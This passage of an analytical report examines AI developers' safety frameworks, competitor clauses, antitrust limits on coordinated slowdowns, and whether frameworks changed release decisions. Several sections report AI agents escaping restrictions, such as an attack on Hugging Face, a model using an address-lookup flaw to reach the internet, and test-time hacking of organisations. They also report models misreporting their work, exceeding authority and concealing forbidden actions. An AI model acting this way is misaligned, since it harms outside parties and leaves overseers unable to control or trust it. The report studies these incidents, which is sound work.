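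Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. Before the February 2026 rewrite, the policy committed Anthropic to strong future safeguards but let it lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

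Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each company acting alone has reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off. It argued that if one developer paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

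Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a bad incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it, and the public might have got a misleading picture of the risk. This criticism is fair but unflattering to Anthropic, because it means the company didn't fully trust itself to apply its own rule.

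thezvi accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For outsiders, the main point of the old safety levels was to tie the company's hands, so that it would have to keep its word when this became expensive or else admit that it hadn't. A "strong argument" doesn't do this if Anthropic is the judge of its own argument.

The escape clause only partly answers this charge. Anyone who read the 2024 policy closely could have known that the pause was conditional. But Anthropic had featured the pause prominently in 2023, and Williams and Freund note that the company failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding. Still, they were less troubled than others when Anthropic dropped the commitment, partly because they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

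Their defence of the change compares three things Anthropic could have done:

- Keep the commitment and actually pause, at the price of falling behind.
- Keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.
- Drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

They preferred the last of these. They also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguards, and valued the new Risk Reports and the roadmap of safety goals.

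This is a good argument for dropping a promise that the company expected to break, but a weaker one for the new policy, because Anthropic still has a reason to understate its marginal risk when it wants the board's approval. The company can now admit that the risk is high and go ahead anyway, which reduces that incentive but also makes it easier to go ahead.

Williams and Freund argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk wouldn't attract the same attention. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. And if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, they argued, the company should have been pushing harder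 for it. Amodei has since moved in that direction. In November he said he would make advocating for safety legislation a priority, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

### A marginal-risk calculation

Suppose there are only two developers. The careful one adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and the careless one adds 1.5. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. The total is:

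0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0

If the careful developer shut down its model, that model's 0.5 points of risk would disappear, but some of its users would move to the careless developer and raise the risk there. If the careless developer's risk rose from 1.5 points to 1.9, the shutdown would reduce total risk by only 0.1. If it rose to 2.2, the shutdown would increase total risk by 0.2.

The result depends on how many users move. Suppose both companies have the same number of users, and the careless company's risk grows in proportion to its customers. The shutdown makes no difference to the total if the share that moves is:

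0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33%

A risk of 1.9 corresponds to about 27% of users moving, and a risk of 2.2 to about 47%. The careful developer would have to predict how many would move before a shutdown that has no close precedent. It has the best data on its customers, but it would lose all its revenue from the model if it concluded that only 27% would move. An honest analyst might not be able to tell the two cases apart, and would find it easy to believe the higher number if their employer needed the revenue.

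The comparison can also mislead by offering only two choices. Suppose the careful developer keeps selling its model but adds safeguards that cut its risk from 0.5 to 0.3, and a tenth of its users leave because of them. Its own risk falls to 0.27 and the careless developer's rises to 1.65:

0.27 + 1.65 = 1.92

This is an improvement on 2.0, and would remain one as long as fewer than one in six users left. So even if a company is right that a shutdown would do no good, releasing the model as it is can still be wrong.

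This calculation omits some effects. The careful developer might spend its revenue on safety research that makes every company's models safer, which is a large part of Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier. But its presence could also push the careless developer to go faster, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. Both effects are harder to estimate than the movement of customers, and a company could use either to get the answer it wanted.

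Having many developers creates a different problem. Suppose ten equally careful companies each add 0.2 points, for the same total of 2.0. If one stops and its users spread out among the other nine, the total hardly changes. Each company can truthfully tell its board that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, so all ten will continue, even though stopping together would eliminate the full 2.0 points.

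### Raising and lowering the standard

Competitor clauses can help with this problem if companies believe each other's promises. A developer considering an expensive safeguard has less to fear if it knows that Anthropic will try to match the safeguard. Amodei calls the wider version of this process a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is the company's own account, but it describes how competition could spread a safeguard without an agreement. The process works best for practices that recruits and customers can see. A company that quietly weakens its internal monitoring may not lose recruits or customers as a result.

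OpenAI's clause could instead allow safeguards to weaken. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless competitor at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than that competitor. If another careful company at 8 had the same clause, it could also drop to 4, and the average for the three companies would fall from more than 6 to less than 4. If the careless company later fell to 1, the other two could lower their safeguards again.

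OpenAI's other conditions are supposed to prevent this. A drop from 8 to 4 would probably increase the overall risk, and OpenAI promises not to lower its safeguards if the increase would be meaningful. But OpenAI makes this estimate itself, and the estimate has all the difficulties of the two-developer example. The condition would be much stronger if an outside evaluator had to check the estimate. The clause could also expire after a few months, so that a company would have to justify its lower safeguards again to keep them.

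### The calls to slow down together

In September 2026 some of the people building these models argued publicly that no company could solve the problem alone. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). He argued that less conscientious people would replace any company that stopped, but that continuing risked taking part in enormous harm. Another Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation a few days earlier because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

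In July, the leading companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment. Anthropic could bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but the rest of his plan needed governments. The US government might issue antitrust waivers so that American companies could coordinate and set safety standards. Democratic governments would seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states, so that their companies didn't speed up while American ones slowed down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of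 Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

Others saw the proposed group as a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) noted that its members were all American and currently the largest companies. It called the plan for evaluators a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic would voluntarily accept a constraint and then ask governments to impose it on everyone else. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

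Il Foglio's argument is only partly convincing. If Anthropic already pays for evaluators and its competitors don't, a rule that applies to everyone removes a disadvantage that Anthropic accepted. The rule gives Anthropic an advantage only if evaluators cost its competitors more, which is plausible for a small newcomer but much less so for Google. The slowdown itself is a stronger reason to suspect a commercial motive. If the leading companies all spent less on new models for a year, each could save a great deal of money without losing its place to another of them. A company outside the group could still catch up, so the leading companies would also have a commercial reason to want the slowdown to bind everyone else.

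OpenAI made its own case for common rules on 30 November, in a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It cited its September pause, which it said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also took up its chief scientist's idea of shared capability limits. To go beyond the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

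OpenAI had also argued in September that international standards could help solve collective-action problems. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported that the standards would give developers shared definitions of good evidence and shared minimums for the rigour of their safeguards. This would fix a weakness of the competitor clauses, which rely on each company guessing how well the others protect their models. But OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards would require judgement. If each developer still judged its own monitoring, careless ones could claim to have met the standard and go ahead.

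### What competition law allows

An American developer can legally slow down on its own, but agreeing with competitors to do so risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal regardless of its effects, but for most other agreements they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

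Safety arguments are hard to make under that test. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence and held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown by claiming that competition makes their products dangerous, which helps explain why Amodei asked for a waiver.

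*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that pacing agreements could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture before condemning it, and it lowers the damages companies face if they lose in court, provided they notified the government of the venture. The Act suits companies that want to work together on studying how to monitor models, but a promise by each company to do less of its own research is much harder to fit under it.

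The companies also have little official guidance. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, but had issued no replacement after comments closed in May. Regulators might worry about even a common safety threshold, aicentral explained, because a company that helps to set it has some influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market.

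A public promise can create antitrust risk if it depends on a competitor's response. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis had explained on a call with investors how it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated, and the commission treated this as an invitation to collude. Anthropic's clauses are much easier to defend because they concern safeguards, not prices, and mostly commit it to doing more. A chief executive who announced "we will delay our next model if you delay yours" would be closer to inviting collusion.

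Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September. They argue that the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't deny that AI development needs to slow for safety, but Tom's Hardware quotes their objection that a private deal "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". To win, they would need to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several chief executives praised the same essay on the same day, which is suggestive but doesn't establish that they settled on any terms.

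Altman argued that companies could start giving the public more confidence in their safety without waiting for an exemption. That is right for much of the work, since they can publish their tests, warn each other about jailbreaks, and develop voluntary standards through an open process, while each decides for itself what to release. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse. But the limits on progress that OpenAI and Amodei want are much riskier than shared tests, because an agreement not to build a model above a certain score limits the quality of the product.

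European law is more explicit about this. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits, among others, agreements that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as standardizing the shape of the tank's filling opening.

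The treaty does allow an exception if the companies show that their agreement improves products or promotes progress, that consumers get a fair share of the gain, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient machines. Buyers would save on electricity, everyone would benefit from less pollution, and the companies would still compete on price and quality.

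An agreement to withhold AI models until they have adequate safeguards would partly resemble the washing-machine case, because it would keep products that can harm the public off the market. An agreement to slow all frontier research would look more like the carmakers' cartel, even if the companies had a much better reason for it. The companies would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and the Commission could point to shared tests and open standards as alternatives. A law imposing the limit would avoid most of these problems in both places, because the companies would be obeying a government rather than each other.

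## Whether the frameworks change release decisions

A framework changes a release decision if the company would have decided differently without it. This is hard to establish, because a company that fears lawsuits, angry customers or a cyberattack might hold back a dangerous model anyway. Outsiders can check whether the framework required the change, whether the company cited the framework at the time, and whether the company acted the same way in cases the framework didn't cover.

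A framework can also affect releases indirectly. It may require a test that reveals an unexpected ability, or give safety staff the standing to raise a serious concern a week before launch. The company might then act for reasons that aren't in the framework.

| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave | Did its framework require this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Tested for almost another week, then released it | Possible help with biological weapons | Probably |
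| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Withheld it from general release | Hacking ability | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Paused some development, delayed release, limited its cyber functions | The Hugging Face incident and the Critical threshold | In part |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled the release | Deception and exceeding its authority | No threshold named |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Released it broadly at the Critical level | Kept Astra's protections | Required safeguards, not limited access |
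| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Put off pretraining until January and paused general releases of advanced models | A higher standard of safety | Not clearly |

### When a threshold was at stake

In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

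Under Anthropic's policy at the time, if a model reached the ASL-3 threshold before the stronger safeguards were ready, the company had to find a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing the launch. A careful company without a policy might have run the same tests, but would have been freer to run them after the launch. The burden on Anthropic was small, however, and the test results were the ones it wanted.

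OpenAI gave up much more by delaying GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal testing, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also tightened its security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the new standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

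Part of Astra's delay had a different cause, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Astra was not involved in the attack, but the pause covered some of its training. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because OpenAI then spent extra time on safety.

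OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra and the Critical threshold as reasons for slowing down, and its timeline partly separates their effects. The emergency stop came before OpenAI had the August evidence, so the threshold can't have caused it. On 7 August, because of that evidence, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for work on Astra, and a significant number of projects stayed paused until engineers had moved them into better-protected systems. Without a Critical threshold, OpenAI would probably still have tightened its security after the incident, but it would have had less reason to single out Astra, which hadn't been involved.

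OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. The model had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, testers also tried it on 20 more recent ones in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

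In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it began the rollout two days later. Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had been unable to rule out the Critical level for 25 days, during which it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By the time it designated Astra Critical, it considered the safeguards sufficient, so the rule required no halt. OpenAI may well have followed the rule, which doesn't clearly cover a model that only might be Critical. But a company that chooses when to make the designation can avoid ever having to halt by waiting until its safeguards are ready.

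The framework also left OpenAI to decide how good the safeguards had to be. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors provide further protection when the model doesn't refuse. Because the framework doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, outsiders can see that the safeguards improved but can't tell whether they were good enough.

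OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical, to all users of several ChatGPT plans and to developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* reported that Terra kept the protections built for Astra, and that OpenAI gave copying invoice details into accounting software as an example of its use. GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, has the same rating but is available only to vetted customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

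A Critical rating therefore requires OpenAI to satisfy itself that the safeguards are adequate for a model's intended users, but it doesn't determine who those users can be. This is sensible because it lets OpenAI treat a model that refuses to write attacks differently from one that customers buy to write them. It also means a broad release at the highest risk level can comply fully with the framework.

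Terra's safety results show how much depends on that judgement. In 48,690 simulated tasks, monitors raised 22 flags at the third severity level or higher, a rate of about 0.045%, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a coding test with several AI agents working together, however, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 samples, or about 14%, compared with 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that simulations may not match real use, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*. At the Critical level, OpenAI's safeguards have to cover a model that acts without permission as well as a malicious user, so the company had to judge that its monitors could catch unauthorised actions by the model.

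### Decisions outside the frameworks

The best-known decision to withhold a model in 2026 didn't depend on a threshold. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

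The policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low for the dangers the policy does cover. It thought the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. This analysis would not have prevented Anthropic from selling the model.

Anthropic deserves credit for being willing to give up sales when no rule required it. But its framework had no threshold for cyber risk, the danger that most affected its most important release decision of the spring. With such a threshold, outsiders would have known in advance what the company would do, and the company would find it harder to decide differently when a competitor is about to launch something similar.

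In June, Anthropic released the next model of this class in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked work in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of partners, according to Anthropic's system card. This fits the company's original explanation that it wanted to develop safeguards before a general release.

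The policy had more influence on what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview, but its publication deadline was open to dispute. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review that was the first of its kind at the company. Anthropic published its risk analysis 42 days later. The policy allowed 30 days if the company determined that an internal model posed significant additional risks. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that is significant. The policy also didn't say how soon the company had to decide, so a slow decision could postpone the deadline.

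OpenAI also stopped training in September without a capability threshold triggering the decision. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

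On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

That bar is not one of the framework's capability thresholds, because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among the research categories. OpenAI hasn't published a minimum score for staying within authority, so we can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than Terra, which OpenAI released a month later despite the unauthorised actions in its coding test, or whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard to a more capable model.

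OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop the release too, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. But the timing was bad for business, because Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. The company planned to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so it didn't lose the whole investment.

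Anthropic's November decision is harder to classify. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was moving technical staff into safety work and setting up computing systems that better protect model weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research its successors.

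In the same month, Anthropic had announced that it met its automated-research threshold, which would have been an obvious reason to delay its next model. But Amodei said publicly that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", WPXI reported. In his essay, he called Anthropic's actions voluntary first steps towards the legislation he was proposing.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only if it has a significant lead or if its competitors are all careful, and Amodei didn't rely on either condition. The work on the threshold may have persuaded him that a delay was necessary. If so, what Anthropic learned while applying the framework influenced the decision, and a company without a framework might have noticed the danger later.

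### Incidents, chips and investors

Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's stops better than thresholds do. In both July and September, the company stopped work because its agents had got past restrictions. OpenAI insisted that its August measures weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and the additional controls on Astra support this. But the breach had shown that a test environment could fail in practice, which must have made the evidence of Critical capability more alarming.

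Other companies had incidents but did not react in the same way. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later, Anthropic announced its own, longer delay and denied that any specific incident had caused it. By then the incidents had increased public pressure on the whole industry, so they may still have contributed.

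A shortage of computing power could produce some of the same decisions. Large models use a lot of it, so a company with too few chips has a reason to limit how many customers can use them. OpenAI's releases partly fit this explanation, since Terra costs a tenth as much per token as Astra. But withholding Astra's hacking functions while selling the rest of the model would save little computing power, and OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses more of it.

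On the surface, Anthropic's delay looks more like the result of a computing shortage, because the company is setting up new computing systems during the same weeks. A company whose new data centre was late might also move pretraining from November to January. There is no sign that this happened at Anthropic, and the company could largely settle the question by reporting how it used its chips during the delay.

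Publicity is a plausible motive for withholding Mythos Preview, because saying that a model is too good at hacking to sell advertises its abilities. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. However, Anthropic's system card described rare cases in which its models took actions they knew to be forbidden and seemed to conceal them. A company interested only in attracting customers would probably have left those cases out.

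Legal pressure is a better alternative explanation for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra than a desire for publicity. The publicity was bad, since customers learned that OpenAI's newest model had misled people in tests. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. If OpenAI had released a model that its own testers had found deceptive, both could have cited it as a strong example.

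Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day it announced the delay, a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. The rise doesn't show that Anthropic delayed to please investors, because Amodei couldn't have known how they would react to news that the company was postponing its next model and holding back new products. The shares had also been trading only since 19 November, and the company's value had reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling sharply, so a large move in a single day may have had other causes.

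The rise does affect how we should interpret future delays. A company that slows down at its own expense gives good evidence that it is sincere, but the evidence is weaker if investors reward the delay. Executives who remember the 15.9% rise may expect a similar reward next time, whatever Anthropic's motives were in November.

### Releases that went ahead despite a gap

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. The report was short and didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model and was keeping its commitments. It had treated the March version as an experiment and planned fuller documentation for the general release.

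Although Google called the release "experimental", anyone could use the model in March, so any danger it posed began then. Google may have completed every test its framework required before that date, but outsiders could not check. A rule requiring a report on the day a model becomes publicly available, whatever the company calls the release, would remove the ambiguity.

xAI was later still. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months, but it missed the deadline in May. It released Grok 4 on 9 July without a safety report. The finished framework and the report both appeared on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, which was unusual because people at competing laboratories seldom comment on each other's launches in this way. In this case the framework can't have influenced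 the release much, because xAI hadn't finished writing it.

In both cases the documents were late, which is a breach of transparency but doesn't prove that the model was dangerous. The companies may have had adequate safeguards all along. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is more serious because it concerns the safeguards themselves.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI developers' promises, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group argued that this violated a new California law requiring developers to follow their published frameworks.

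OpenAI replied that it had followed its framework. It said the extra protections were required only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

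This interpretation makes some sense, because a model that can find a software flaw but loses track of its task after an hour is much less dangerous on its own than one that can work for days. But OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy as a research category because it didn't yet have mature tests for it, so its defence depended on showing that the model lacked an ability the company couldn't measure well. OpenAI also chose the reading of an ambiguous rule that let it go ahead with the release unchanged. In the framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and the dispute shows how much freedom the company has to decide what that promise covers.

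Later events made the allegation look more important, although they don't prove it. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring before the Hugging Face attack hadn't covered every internal run in which models used tools. Different models carried out that attack, so it isn't evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack. The company had protected its customers' use of models better than some of its own research, and a framework that concentrates on release decisions is likely to leave gaps in the protection of internal research.

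### What the FTC could enforce

In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC has no general power to enforce a voluntary safety framework, but Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices, and a company can break that law by failing to do what it told the public it would do.

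To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. It could easily make that case against a company that promised to test every model for help with biological weapons and then sold one without testing it. "We will strongly consider a pause" would be much harder to enforce, because a company can consider a pause and decide against it. Adding conditions to a framework therefore leaves the FTC less to enforce.

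GPT-5.3-Codex would fall between these examples. The FTC could argue that customers reasonably understood the framework to require protections that the model lacked. OpenAI could answer that its interpretation was reasonable and that it published this interpretation with the model. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which might be easier if the customer were a bank that chose a supplier partly because of its safety policy than if it were a student who had never heard of the Preparedness Framework.

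The FTC could bring an unfairness case even if a company had broken no promise. It would have to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits didn't outweigh the harm. It has used this rule against companies with poor data security, including the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole customers' payment details. An AI company whose agents broke into another business during a badly isolated test could face a similar argument, although the FTC would have to explain how harm to an outside business reached consumers.

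The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of its main ways to recover money for consumers. The FTC more often negotiates an order about the company's future conduct. These orders commonly last 20 years, may require regular outside assessments, and carry fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to a privacy order that took effect in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

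An order of this kind could turn parts of a developer's voluntary framework into binding duties. The FTC could require the company to carry out the tests it had advertised, keep records of its release decisions and let an outside assessor check them. But because the FTC would be enforcing the company's own promises, it would find it much harder to argue under Section 5 that an honestly described threshold was too high. It would also have little basis for a deception case against a company that had promised little. This gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, unless a law sets a minimum.

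### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to assess the companies more systematically. Most grade the quality of a framework or how much information a company publishes, but these grades don't show whether the framework changed a decision.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published an assessment of twelve frameworks in December 2025, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and who is responsible for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or clearly specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development.

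The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. AI developers can't yet calculate the probability of a catastrophe as nuclear engineers can, so a company that doesn't give a number may just be being honest. A more basic limit is that SaferAI graded documents, so a company could improve its score by writing better rules even if it never followed them. Anthropic would get no credit for withholding Mythos Preview, because its policy didn't require it to.

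The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the winter 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies using evidence on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or lower. An expert panel can consider things that a checklist would miss, such as whether a company punishes employees who speak out. But the grades combine so many subjects that a better whistleblowing policy could offset a worse release decision, and the institute itself campaigns for much stricter regulation of AI.

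*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers associated with Stanford, came closer to a study of compliance. It used public evidence to score sixteen companies on the promises they had made to the US government in 2023. Those promises were broader than the safety frameworks and covered subjects such as labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

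The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged:

17 × 16 ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. Some companies that scored zero may have had good security and kept quiet about it, which is often sensible. The study therefore measured whether the public could verify that companies had kept their promises.

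METR compared the texts of the twelve frameworks but did not score compliance. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go beyond comparing texts, but they cover only one company and mostly evaluate whether its risk assessment was sound rather than whether that assessment affected a launch.

A study of release decisions would need records that companies rarely publish. The most useful would be the launch date planned before safety testing, the actual date, and each reason for the difference. The study would also need to include launches that the framework did not change, since the public usually hears about the delays. An embedded evaluator could collect this information and publish it a few months after each release, to avoid revealing product plans in advance. With twenty or thirty launches recorded, researchers could compare how often a threshold, an incident or an ordinary engineering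 problem changed a launch date.

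## Restricted access to the strongest models

A developer that considers a model too dangerous for general sale often still gives it to some customers. This makes sense in cybersecurity, because the people who fix software need to find its flaws just as much as the people who exploit it. The developer can't remove the dangerous ability without removing the useful one, so it tries to choose users who won't abuse it. In doing so, it also decides which companies get a better tool than their competitors.

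### How the programmes work

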